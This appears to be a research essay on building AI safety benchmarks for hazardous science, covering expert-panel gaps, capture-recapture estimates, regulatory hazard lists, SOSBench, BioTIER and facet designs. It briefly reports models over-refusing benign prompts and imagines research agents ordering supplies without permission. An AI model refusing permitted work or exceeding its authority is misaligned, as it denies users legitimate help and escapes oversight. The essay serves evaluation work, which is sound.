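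### What two careful teams find

Structured methods still miss a lot. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran two workshops on the same day at a London service where pharmacists monitor patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. One used SWIFT, in which facilitators ask "what if" questions at each step of the work. The other used HFMEA, a slower method in which the team works out how each step could fail and rates the likelihood and severity of each failure. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer, and both groups worked from the same diagram of the service.

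SWIFT produced a list of 61 risks in two hours, and HFMEA produced a list of 72 in six. Fewer than half of the risks on either list were also on the other. Neither list overlapped much with the risks the service already knew about from investigating incidents, interviewing staff and holding board meetings.

The workshops differed in both method and people, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. But Potts and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which two groups applied the same method, failure modes and effects analysis, to the same process. The groups found few of the same risks, so changing only the people can produce a very different list.

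Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports better results for HAZOP. When two equivalent expert teams studied the same industrial unit, 80% of their findings overlapped, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a firm's brief description of its own work. An industrial unit is also easier to analyse, because the team can follow the pipes on a drawing. Hazardous research has no such drawing, so evaluators should probably expect results closer to those of the warfarin clinic.

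### Missing branches

Evaluators often show experts a draft and ask what is missing, as the Bacterial Biothreat Schema team did with its ten experts. People are bad at answering this question. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a fault tree for a car that won't start, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarizes the results. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a seventh called "all other problems".

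College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a version with three branches removed. The researchers warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. People who noticed the gap should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers then repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

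| Who saw a pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted | "Other" as people estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The figures for the full tree come from 93 students and 13 mechanics. Most of the missing share went to the branches that people could still see. In the first group of students, for example, the battery's share was 43%, compared with 26% on the full tree. A second study found that people with a pruned tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall. Experts might likewise judge an attack or accident to be less likely if part of the threat scenario was left out of the diagram.

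In the study by Slovic and colleagues, the mechanics moved only about 41% of the missing share into "other", while students with the same pruned tree moved about 16%. The paper describes the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but the difference suggests that expertise helps somewhat. Although there were too few mechanics to put much weight on this result alone, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but still didn't adjust enough.

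Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether the error arose because subjects reasonably trusted whoever drew the tree to include the important branches. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was and found that credibility explained none of the error. The main cause was availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The error was larger when it was unclear which category a cause belonged to.

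Asking people to think harder can even backfire. In *Ease of Recall*, people who had to list more reasons for a failure then gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who listed fewer. The suggested explanation is that people struggle to produce a long list and take the difficulty as a sign that few reasons are left. This affected people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled.

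An expert panel's approval of a draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft is complete. Evaluators would do better to collect the experts' own lists before showing them the draft. They could also use the experiment to test their panel, by deleting ten known tasks from the draft and counting how many the experts restore. If the experts restore only four, they have probably also missed many of the draft's real gaps.

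### How SecureBio built BioTIER

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal benchmark of the same name, which the biosecurity organization SecureBio built using several of these precautions. Models should refuse 398 of its 542 prompts when ordinary users send them, and answer the other 144.

The team first defined three sets of content: the narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, other dual-use research of concern, and related biology that models should discuss freely. It divided each set into themes and each theme into categories. Then 15 experts with doctorates and expertise in fields such as virology, microbiology and biosecurity wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval.

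After approving the prompts, the team checked whether they covered every theme, every type of biological agent (including viruses, bacteria, toxins and fungi) and a range of writing styles. Two of Google's Gemini models helped by scoring each prompt for detail, creativity, practicality and the skill it implied. Experts then wrote more prompts to fill any gaps, and these went through the same review.

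The second round of writing is a sensible precaution, but it can fill gaps only in themes the classification already includes. If one theme has two prompts and neighbouring themes have twenty, the shortage is easy to see in a table. A danger without a theme has no row in that table, so the coverage looks complete even though the danger is missing.

BioTIER has a harmless example of this. Its published metadata include the theme, the biological agent and the likely skill of the person asking, among other things, but have no field for language. A table of those fields could be full even if every prompt were in English. Marshall and colleagues do list multilingual prompts and multi-turn conversations among the things they haven't tested. They found these gaps by thinking about how people use models, and would not have found them by counting prompts per theme.

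When the researchers tested 52 models, most answered every hazardous prompt in one theme. Even for the four models that refused most reliably, this theme accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts they wrongly answered. The researchers withhold the theme's name for safety. They could detect this weakness only because the classification already included the theme before anyone wrote a prompt.

Consensus approval helps limit overcoverage, because a prompt that doesn't belong has to get past several people, but it may increase undercoverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three reviewers must independently approve each prompt, and that each approves 95% of familiar kinds of prompts but only 70% of unfamiliar kinds. All three would approve about 86% of the familiar prompts (0.95³) and 34% of the unfamiliar ones (0.7³). A team can limit this loss by keeping the rejected prompts and asking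 a specialist in the relevant field to review them again.

### Estimating how many tasks are missing

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists can catch some, tag and release them, and then make a second catch. If half of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about half of the population. This method, capture-recapture, also works with lists of tasks, where one panel's list is the first catch and another panel's list is the second.

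Suppose panel A lists 60 tasks, panel B lists 50, and 30 tasks are on both lists. Panel A found 30 of panel B's 50 tasks, or 60%. If panel A was just as good at finding tasks in general, its 60 tasks are 60% of the total, and the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. The usual way to write this is:

estimated total = (tasks on list A × tasks on list B) / tasks on both lists = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the panels identified 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different tasks, so about 20 of the estimated 100 are missing. The formula doesn't show which ones, but evaluators can use the number to decide whether to recruit another panel.

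The calculation assumes that the panels are independent, so that a task on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when the experts have the same training. Suppose a standard doctoral programme in microbiology would bring the 100 tasks to mind, and there are another 50 that involve robotic equipment nobody on either panel has used. Both panels miss all 50. The lists still have 60 and 50 entries with 30 in common, so the estimate is still 100. The panels have found 80 of 150 tasks, or 53%, but the formula gives 80%.

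Shared training also makes the estimate too low in less extreme cases, where some tasks are merely harder to think of. Say that 50 of 100 tasks are textbook material and the other 50 are obscure. Each panel has a 90% chance of listing a textbook task and a 20% chance of listing an obscure one, so each lists about 45 + 10 = 55 tasks. On average they have 50 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.2² = 42.5 tasks in common, and the estimate is 55 × 55 / 42.5, or about 71. The panels have found 67 or 68 tasks between them, so they appear to have missed about four when they have actually missed more than 30.

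Let *a* and *b* be the average chances that panels A and B list a task, and let *c* be the covariance of those chances across tasks. The covariance is positive when tasks that are easy for one panel to list are also easy for the other. If the true number of tasks is *N*, the estimate is about *N* × *ab* / (*ab* + *c*), which is correct when *c* is zero and too low when *c* is positive. Panels with very different backgrounds can make *c* negative, and then the estimate is too high. For example, a panel of microbiologists and a panel of customs officers might have only 10 tasks in common, and the estimate would be 300. Evaluators who recruit similar experts should treat the estimate as a minimum.

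Evaluators need only one panel to estimate how many tasks the experts missed if they keep each expert's list separate. They can use a formula that ecologists use to estimate unseen species, based on how many species they have seen exactly once and exactly twice. If the experts name 80 tasks in all, with 24 named by only one expert and 12 named by exactly two, the number still missing is at least about 24² / (2 × 12) = 24. If many tasks appear on only one list, another expert would probably add new ones. Evaluators can't do this calculation if they have only a merged list with the duplicates deleted.

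### Capture-recapture in use

Safety engineers have used this method on real hazards. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied it at the UK Ministry of Defence, where two contractors competing to supply the same equipment each kept a log of its hazards. A safety auditor compared the logs halfway through the assessment, and a second compared them at the end without seeing the first auditor's results.

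| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Found by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

The midpoint figures leave out some optional extras that the ministry later dropped. By the end, each contractor had apparently found 85–88% of the hazards, and the combined list was missing less than one.

That last figure is hard to believe. The contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard, used similar techniques, and had staff of similar ability. Caseley and colleagues count these similarities as reasons for confidence. The similarities do make it fairer to compare the contractors, but they make it harder to estimate what both missed, because similar teams tend to overlook the same things. Caseley and colleagues themselves warn that the results can be biased if some hazards are easier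 to find than others.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the same hazard. The auditors could easily match "Exposure to excessive noise" with "High audible noise level". They had more trouble when one contractor wrote "Human error" and the other had separate entries for stress, poor training and poor manuals. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been about 55, with almost four hazards missing instead of one. In the warfarin study, two researchers who matched the risks independently agreed only moderately at first, with a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

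The warfarin study didn't use capture-recapture, but we can use its numbers to estimate roughly how many risks two workshops can miss. At most 30 of the 61 SWIFT risks were also among the 72 HFMEA risks, so the formula gives a total of at least 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146 risks. If the overlap was 30, the workshops would have found 103 of them and missed more than 40.

No published AI benchmark seems to have used capture-recapture to estimate how many hazardous tasks its experts overlooked. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead calculates a limit on how much a single test result can change one's beliefs about a model. Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites finds them adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones. That calculation covers only harms the evaluators already test for, so any they left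 off the list add to the shortfall. Capture-recapture would take little extra work. A team with 15 experts could divide them at random into two groups before the first round of listing and compare the groups' lists before merging them.

### Who sits on the panel

The choice of experts affects which tasks end up on the list at least as much as how they are asked. BioTIER's experts all had doctorates, which suits them to deciding which biological information is dangerous. They are less obviously suited to imagining what an untrained person would ask, although the benchmark includes prompts meant to sound like a novice's. Novices, like those who wrote some of the Bacterial Biothreat Schema's questions, won't know the names of most steps, but they can show where a beginner gets stuck, which experts often forget.

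People with operational experience know things that other experts may miss. For misuse, these could be investigators or customs officers, who know how people obtain things and get caught. For accidents, they could be technicians, maintenance staff and waste collectors, who see what happens after the scientists leave. For research agents, evaluators need people who have run automated equipment overnight and know what the software does when a run fails.

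Seniority can be a poor guide to how many hazards an expert will find. Caseley and colleagues describe a case from earlier research on hazard identification in which the most experienced practitioner found the fewest.

The same concerns apply to red teams. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's composition and instructions can significantly influence which risks it covers, and that failing to find risks doesn't mean they are low. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for including the public because red teaming aims to cover a system's whole "harm surface". Public involvement seems reasonable for accidents and for agents that exceed their instructions, but it is much harder to justify for biological weapons, because a public list of ways to cause harm would itself be dangerous.

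Evaluators also need a way to add risks that the panel or red team discovers later. A review of AI developers' safety policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives NVIDIA 10% on this point because the company's policy lets red-team findings add only risks that it had specified in advance. The review recommends that the company use open-ended red teaming and re-examine other areas when it discovers a new risk. For a benchmark, this would mean revising the classification before commissioning new items.

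### Language models as an extra source

A language model could act as another panel member, or go through hundreds of guide-word combinations, which would be tedious for people. There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether models find hazardous research tasks that experts miss. BioTIER used models to score prompts that people had written.

A model would make a poor second panel for capture-recapture. It has learned from much of the same literature as the experts, so it will tend to list the same tasks, and the estimate of how many tasks they missed will be too low. Asking the same model twice is worse, because both lists come from the same training. A model is more useful for suggesting additions to the experts' list, which the experts can then accept or reject.

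Safeguards could also make a model's list of dangerous tasks incomplete. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused most reliably in BioTIER's tests, declined 96% of the hazardous prompts and also 24% of those it should have answered, mostly ones close to the boundary. Such a model would probably leave out many of the entries that matter most. The omissions could also change over time. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro a few weeks after its first run, its refusal rate on the same hazardous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%.

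## Starting from regulations and lists of controlled hazards

Evaluators can use an existing list of hazards as a sampling frame instead of writing their own. Governments, treaty organizations and standards bodies publish lists of what they consider dangerous enough to control. Some name materials, such as a bacterium or a nerve agent. Others name types of experiment, whatever the material, or precautions that employers have to take. The choice of list determines what the benchmark score measures, though evaluators may not notice this when they choose.

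### Listed agents and chemicals

In the United States, a laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it can possess certain pathogens and toxins, called select agents. The program also restricts who may handle them and sets rules for physical security. Because the rules apply to possession of listed materials, they cover routine experiments with a listed bacterium but not reckless experiments with an unlisted one.

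The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, has three lists of chemicals called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. The schedules determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may check. But the treaty counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon if somebody intends it for a prohibited purpose, whether or not it is on a schedule. An evaluator who samples tasks only from the scheduled chemicals is therefore using a narrower definition than the treaty does.

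When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list the Novichok agents. The treaty's members agreed to add them in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. A benchmark drawn from the schedules in early 2019 would have omitted these agents, even though one had already killed someone.

### Seven types of experiment

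The best-known list of experiment types comes from the National Academies' 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee recommended that experts review seven types of experiment before anyone carries them out, whichever microbe they involve.

Later US policy borrowed heavily from this list. A 2012 policy combined it with a list of materials, covering seven types of experiment but only with 15 named agents and toxins. An evaluator could have made a grid of the 7 × 15 = 105 combinations and drawn items from every cell, but the grid would have left out dangerous experiments with any other agent.

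The government broadened the rules in 2024 but has since replaced that version. Institutions had prepared for it to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, the White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

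The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work on a biological agent that is meant to produce one of seven outcomes, does produce one, or carries a substantial risk of doing so, if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes correspond roughly to the Fink committee's categories:

| Fink report, 2004 | US policy, 2026 |
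|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of an immunization |
| Resistance to useful antibiotics or antivirals | Resistance to useful preventive measures or treatments, or evading detection |
| Evading diagnosis or detection | Included in the category above |
| Making a microbe more virulent | Enhancing an agent's harmful consequences |
| Making a pathogen more transmissible | Increasing an agent's stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate |
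| Changing which hosts it infects | Changing which hosts or tissues it infects |
| Weaponizing an agent or toxin | No separate category, but stability and dissemination cover part of it |
| No separate category | Making a host population more susceptible |
| No separate category (synthesizing smallpox is an example of weaponization) | Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent |

The bigger change is that the policy now applies to any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, supplies or natural resources, rather than depending on a list of agents. The U.S. Government describes this as a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. In the commentary *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes case-by-case review of borderline research because no number of lists can cover everything the life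 sciences might produce.

That is probably right for oversight, but it makes the policy harder to use as a sampling frame, because evaluators can't draw a random sample from a phrase like "significant negative societal consequences". They can use such a definition to test whether an item they have already written belongs in the universe. This helps prevent overcoverage, but experts still have to think of the items.

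As of early October 2026, the details of the policy are unsettled. Funding agencies were given 120 days, until mid-November, to publish guidance on how they will apply it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps research that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH's own requirements are ready. The select agent rules and export controls remain in force.

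The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make what was designed. This may be a reasonable line for funding, but a language model works entirely on the computational side of it. An evaluator who copied the policy's boundary would therefore leave out some of the tasks with which a model can help most.

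### Workplace safety rules

Laboratory safety rules are designed to protect laboratory workers and the surrounding area. The US standard for chemical laboratories, for example, requires employers to have a written plan covering topics such as fume hoods, training and medical care after an exposure. These rules suit a benchmark on accidents because they yield many mundane items that would not interest an attacker.

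The Fink committee concluded that the existing guidelines for genetic engineering might keep laboratory workers and their surroundings safe, but that they did not address the possibility of somebody misusing the tools or knowledge as a weapon.

Even for accidents, a rule may cover only the technology that worried people when they wrote it. NIH introduced its guidelines for research with recombinant DNA almost 50 years ago, and they still cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, although naturally occurring pathogens can also infect laboratory workers. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would extend the rules to all biohazards.

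In its summary of the changes, NIH (2026) defines these as work with a known or potential risk to human health that involves disease-causing agents found in nature, genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms other than plants, or toxins and prions. Cells and organisms containing any of these also count. A pathogen that only affects wheat would fall outside this definition, but the gain-of-function policy explicitly includes agents that harm plants. Two current lists from the same government therefore differ on what is biologically hazardous.

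The draft would also require institutions to report infections acquired in the laboratory, releases that could endanger the community, and every incident at the two highest containment levels, including those where exposure was only possible. For a benchmark on accidents, these reports could be a better frame than the rules because they record what went wrong. They would still miss accidents that nobody noticed or reported.

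### What changes with the list

The table below shows how each kind of list treats five activities, using the select agent rules, the 2026 policy's outcomes and laboratory safety rules as examples.

| Activity | List of agents | List of experiment types | Workplace safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a select agent in an unregistered laboratory | Covered | Not covered | Covered as an exposure risk |
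| Making an unlisted microbe spread more easily | Not covered | Covered if the consequences could be serious | Covered as an exposure risk |
| Overheating an ordinary reaction until the vessel bursts | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Designing a new biological agent on a computer, with no laboratory work | Not covered | Generally not prohibited | Not covered |
| A research agent ordering ordinary supplies without permission | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

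A list of agents misses dangerous methods applied to unlisted organisms. A list of experiment types covers those methods but misses most accidents, such as a burst vessel, because they are not outcomes that researchers intended to study. Evaluators can combine lists, as Statistics Canada recommends for incomplete sampling frames. The combined list would cover the first three activities but not the last two.

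Every kind of list also lags behind new science. The Fink committee said that its seven types covered only microbial threats and would need to expand. Two years later, Virginia Tech's *Study calls for safeguards against misuse of advances in life sciences* (2006) described a follow-up report that urged scientists to consider synthetic microorganisms and new ways of manipulating or killing a host organism. The 2026 policy includes the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. A list of pathogens in laboratories could not include them, because nobody has made a mirror organism.

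### How SOSBench turns regulations into prompts

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SOSBench*, built a benchmark from lists like these. It has 3,000 prompts that a model should refuse to carry out, 500 in each of six domains. The researchers started with different documents for each domain:

| Domain | Main sources | What the terms name |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | NFPA 704, a US standard for labelling hazardous materials | Highly flammable and unstable chemicals |
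| Biology | US quarantine rules and the infectious-disease chapter of ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases | Infectious and parasitic diseases |
| Medicine | Other chapters of ICD-11 | Physical illnesses, body parts and organs |
| Pharmacology | A US government list of drugs of abuse and Schedule III of the controlled substances | Addictive drugs and medicines |
| Physics | International rules for transporting radioactive material, and US laws on weapons, exports and domestic security | Radioactive isotopes and weapon technologies |
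| Psychology | The mental-disorders chapter of ICD-11 and the DSM-5, a psychiatric manual | Psychological conditions |

The construction then went as follows:

1. Experts read the documents and extracted basic terms. In chemistry, for instance, they kept only chemicals with the highest rating, level 4, for both flammability and instability.
2. The researchers expanded these into a database of scientific terms. For chemicals and drugs they looked up other names in PubChem, a public chemistry database, and removed registry numbers and similar codes.
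3. They put the terms into templates to make initial prompts. Some templates came from AdvBench, an older benchmark of harmful instructions, and the team wrote others with real incidents in mind.
4. A program sampled terms, chose an existing prompt for each, and had GPT-4o-mini write a new version. The model had to keep the term but could change what the prompt asked for.
5. Three small language models answered each new prompt, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful. The score was the number of small models that gave a harmful answer, from 0 to 3.
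6. The program repeated steps 4 and 5. The researchers then sampled 500 prompts per domain from the resulting pool and inspected them by hand.

In step 4, the program draws terms with equal probability from those that don't yet have a prompt with a score of 3. For each term, it then picks one prompt with a probability proportional to the prompt's score plus one. If a term has three prompts with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the program picks them with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A prompt that has already produced some harmful answers is therefore more likely to have descendants.

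When a benchmark samples by term, a substance with many names can take up more of it. PubChem had 91 synonyms for the explosive TNT, and Jiang and colleagues give 17 examples of entries they kept, including "trinitrotoluol", two chemical formulas, and separate entries for wet and dry TNT. If a frame contains ten substances, one with 17 names and nine with one name each, a random draw from the 26 names will pick the first substance 65% of the time. Synonyms are still useful for testing whether a model recognizes a hazard under an unfamiliar name. To keep that test without giving more weight to substances with many names, an evaluator could draw a substance first and then one of its names.

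Validation with small models can introduce undercoverage too. If none of them gives a harmful answer to several versions of a question about a term, the researchers infer that a stronger model would either refuse or lack the knowledge, and they exclude the prompt. The inference is weak when the small models failed because they lacked the knowledge, since a larger model might have it and give a harmful answer. A benchmark of specialist knowledge should be most useful in these cases.

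### How much of the benchmark comes from the regulations

NFPA 704 also rates chemicals for health hazards, but SOSBench takes its chemistry terms only from the flammability and instability ratings. This excludes highly poisonous chemicals that neither burn easily nor explode. The chemistry score therefore measures risks from fires and explosions, and provides little information about the chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

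Biology has a similar mismatch. Its terms are names of human diseases, so the two documents provide no terms for pathogens that attack only crops. The ICD-11 chapter also classifies any infection a patient might have, so it includes athlete's foot and head lice as well as plague.

The sources for medicine and psychology can hardly be called hazard regulations. Doctors use ICD-11 and the DSM-5 to record diagnoses, and an organ or a diagnosis is not a controlled hazard. Jiang and colleagues say that every prompt contains a concept that an authority identifies as hazardous or high-risk, which is true of a level 4 explosive but not of these terms. The danger in the medicine and psychology prompts has to come from what the user asks the model to do with the term.

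The regulations don't supply the activity in the prompt in any domain. It comes from the templates, GPT-4o-mini and a general collection of harmful requests that the model drew on. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 sort the finished prompts, it put 41% under illicit behaviour, 26% under unlicensed advice and high-risk decisions, 15% under misinformation and only 4% under violence and terrorism. By type of task, the largest group was "misuse writing", at 37.1%, followed by instructions and procedures at 24.1%. Another team could start from the same documents, use different templates and get a very different mix. SOSBench is more fairly described as sampling hazardous-sounding terms from official documents and activities from wherever the templates came from.

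More prompts would not change this. The benchmark also has a 300-prompt version, drawn at random from the full 3,000, and scores on the two versions correlated at 0.997. So 50 prompts per domain are enough to reproduce the overall result, but both versions come from the same sampling frame and have the same gaps.

### Why use somebody else's list

An official list makes a benchmark's coverage easier for outsiders to check than an expert panel does. Anyone can look up which chemicals have an NFPA rating of 4 and check whether the benchmark includes them. If a list has 80 entries and the benchmark has items for 60, it covers 75% of the list, and an outsider can name the missing 20. By contrast, only vetted users can see the ordered list of tasks in the Bacterial Biothreat Schema.

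The starting point is also repeatable. Two teams that apply the same cutoff to the same edition of a standard should get nearly the same terms, whereas the two workshops at the warfarin clinic had fewer than half of their risks in common. The teams can still differ in later choices, such as the templates. Evaluators also need to record the edition they used, because the list will change.

Official lists also have some legitimacy. NIH held six regional listening sessions before drafting its biosafety policy and is taking public comments until October 19, 2026. A developer who thinks a model should answer questions about a listed substance has to explain why the regulator was wrong, which is harder than dismissing the opinion of a few researchers.

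The main argument against borrowing a list is that it was written for a different purpose, such as deciding who needs a licence, what customs officers should stop or which laboratories to inspect. Transport regulations include radioactive isotopes because people ship them. A list may omit a common material that is easy to misuse because licensing every buyer would be impractical, and it may omit a dangerous idea because inspectors cannot physically detect it.

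The National Academies' Fink committee didn't intend its seven types of experiment as a complete catalogue either. It chose them to illustrate what needs discussion, and wanted experts to judge each experiment on its merits. It preferred this kind of self-governance to regulations defining which research is appropriate. An evaluator who writes the same number of benchmark items for each type treats the types as equally important hazards, which the committee didn't claim.

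Lists also vary between countries and fields. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are mostly American or from leading global institutions, and may not reflect the legal and ethical standards of other countries. Regulators have paid attention to explosives and pathogens for decades, so evaluators can find long, detailed lists for them. A benchmark with 500 prompts in every domain can look balanced even when some domains' lists describe their hazards much better than others do.

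### Fields with no list

Some fields, such as sociology and much of computer science, have no equivalent of the select agent list. The easiest response is to leave them out, but then the benchmark covers only what governments have chosen to regulate, and readers may assume the missing fields are safe. A field may lack a list because it has few hazards, or because its hazards are new, hard to police or not the responsibility of any particular agency.

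Evaluators can instead borrow a list made for another purpose, as SOSBench does with medical classifications. This provides plenty of terms, but evaluators then have to decide which uses of those terms are dangerous. For some fields, rules about conduct would be a better source. In economics, for instance, the particular kinds of market manipulation that securities law prohibits are more relevant to an evaluator than a glossary.

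*SciHazard* (2026) starts from realistic misuse scenarios and covers 12 disciplines, including sociology, economics, law, computer science and environmental science. This range is useful because other science benchmarks ignore some of these fields. *SciHazard* has 3,000 questions, as SOSBench does, but averages 250 per discipline compared with SOSBench's 500. Because its scenarios don't come from an official list, readers can't count what is missing, and the number of disciplines shows only that each has some questions.

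A definition based on outcomes, like the one in the 2026 policy, could help here. Evaluators could ask specialists which activities in their field might seriously damage public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, and use the answers as a first list. The specialists would have to come from the field in question because, as the National Academies committee warned, expertise in one field may not be enough to understand why a result matters in another.

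## Classifying research by field, step and type of risk

Evaluators who have no existing list to borrow can build a sampling frame by classifying research in several ways, such as by scientific field, project stage and how harm could arise, and then writing items for each combination. The resulting grid can show gaps that are hard to see in a plain list. For example, evaluators can see that the cell for purchasing in materials science is empty even if none of their experts thought of purchasing.

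### Guttman's mapping sentence

The sociologist and statistician Louis Guttman developed this approach from the 1950s onward for questionnaires and psychological tests. He called each classification a facet and the overall plan a facet design. The categories in a facet should not overlap, and together they should cover every case. Guttman showed how the facets fit together by writing them into a "mapping sentence", which offers a choice of words for each facet and ends with the possible responses.

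A mapping sentence for AI systems in research might look like this:

> A user with (no harmful purpose / a hidden harmful purpose / an openly harmful purpose) asks an AI system for help with the (question / literature / design / procurement / execution / monitoring / analysis / publication) of a project in (one of six fields), where harm could come from (carrying out the work / its results), and the system responds (safely / unsafely).

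Choosing one option from each facet gives a description of an item: "A user with no harmful purpose asks an AI system for help with the monitoring of a project in chemistry, where harm could come from carrying out the work, and the system responds safely or unsafely." An evaluator could then write an item that fits the description. For example, an agent is watching the heated vessel from the earlier example, and the temperature reading hasn't changed for 20 minutes although the heater is on. A safe response would be to suspect a faulty probe, turn off the heater and alert a person.

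The sentence also helps evaluators find faults in their categories. If they can't decide which category fits an item, two categories overlap or one is missing. Guttman expected items with more categories in common to give more similar results, and evaluators can check this once they have tested some models. If results on two chemistry items are no more alike than results on a chemistry item and a physics item, evaluators learn little about the models by dividing items by field.

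A facet is worth including if results differ between its categories. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains four questions about each of 404 laboratory scenarios, covering common hazards, effects on the laboratory environment, improper operation and likely incidents. Models averaged 70% on common hazards but 53% on improper operation. A benchmark that covered only common hazards would have made the models look considerably safer.

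The type of AI system can matter more than the type of question. In *SciHazard*, OpenAI's o3 refused 82% of the hazardous questions, while o3 Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, refused 45%. An evaluator who tests only the chat model could easily overestimate how often the agent would refuse the same questions.

### The steps of a research project

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system with four stages and names the main risk at each one. The Thinker comes up with ideas, which may have dangerous uses. The Experimenter writes code and uses tools, so its risks concern the safety of tools and procedures. The Writer may disclose hazardous information, and the Reviewer makes a final ethical assessment. The stages come from an earlier system introduced in *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

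These stages suit software whose product is a paper. To cover laboratory work, evaluators have to split up the Experimenter stage and add steps done away from the computer. The eight steps in the table are one way to do this.

| Step | Closest stage in *SciTrace* | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Thinker | The project would be dangerous even if it went exactly as planned |
| Literature | Experimenter, using search tools | A search turns scattered facts into a guide to misuse, or misses a known hazard |
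| Design | Experimenter | The procedure leaves out a precaution or is wrong for the size of the batch |
| Procurement | None | Somebody obtains a controlled material, or an agent buys something without permission |
| Execution | Experimenter, in simulation | A fire, an exposure or a release |
| Monitoring | None | Nobody acts on an alarm or notices a faulty reading |
| Analysis | Experimenter | A mistake makes a hazardous product look safe |
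| Publication | Writer and Reviewer | The paper gives an attacker useful details, or reports a false safety result |

The Experimenter stage covers four of the eight steps, so a single score for it could hide a weakness in any of them. Procurement and monitoring have no equivalent stage, yet an agent at these steps may spend money or watch equipment while nobody is around.

Even the longer list, which ends with writing a paper, leaves out cleaning up. LabSafety Bench, by contrast, includes material on biohazardous waste. Evaluators could add disposal as a ninth step or include it in execution, but they need to say which, or item writers may assume that someone else is covering it.

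Researchers can also leave out a step when they run a benchmark. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared AI research systems on 20 biology tasks but left out the experiments because the tasks didn't work with that part of the software. The comparison therefore covers only literature review and writing, although the full system also uses experimental tools.

### Where the categories come from

*SafeScientist* also introduces SciSafetyBench, a benchmark with 240 research tasks and 120 tasks that involve scientific tools. The research tasks cover physics, chemistry, biology, materials science, information science and medicine. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues sort them into four types of risk, for which they cite Tang and colleagues:

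- The user openly asks for something malicious.
- The user hides a harmful purpose behind a request that looks benign.
- The user means no harm, but the task may accidentally cause some.
- The task looks neutral, but carrying it out involves safety hazards.

*SciTrace* uses the same benchmark but gives the fourth type as "multi-step tool trajectories". The original definition does not mention sequences of steps, so a single hazardous procedure would fit it. Someone who read only *SciTrace* would conclude that a quarter of the tasks test whether harmless steps add up to something dangerous.

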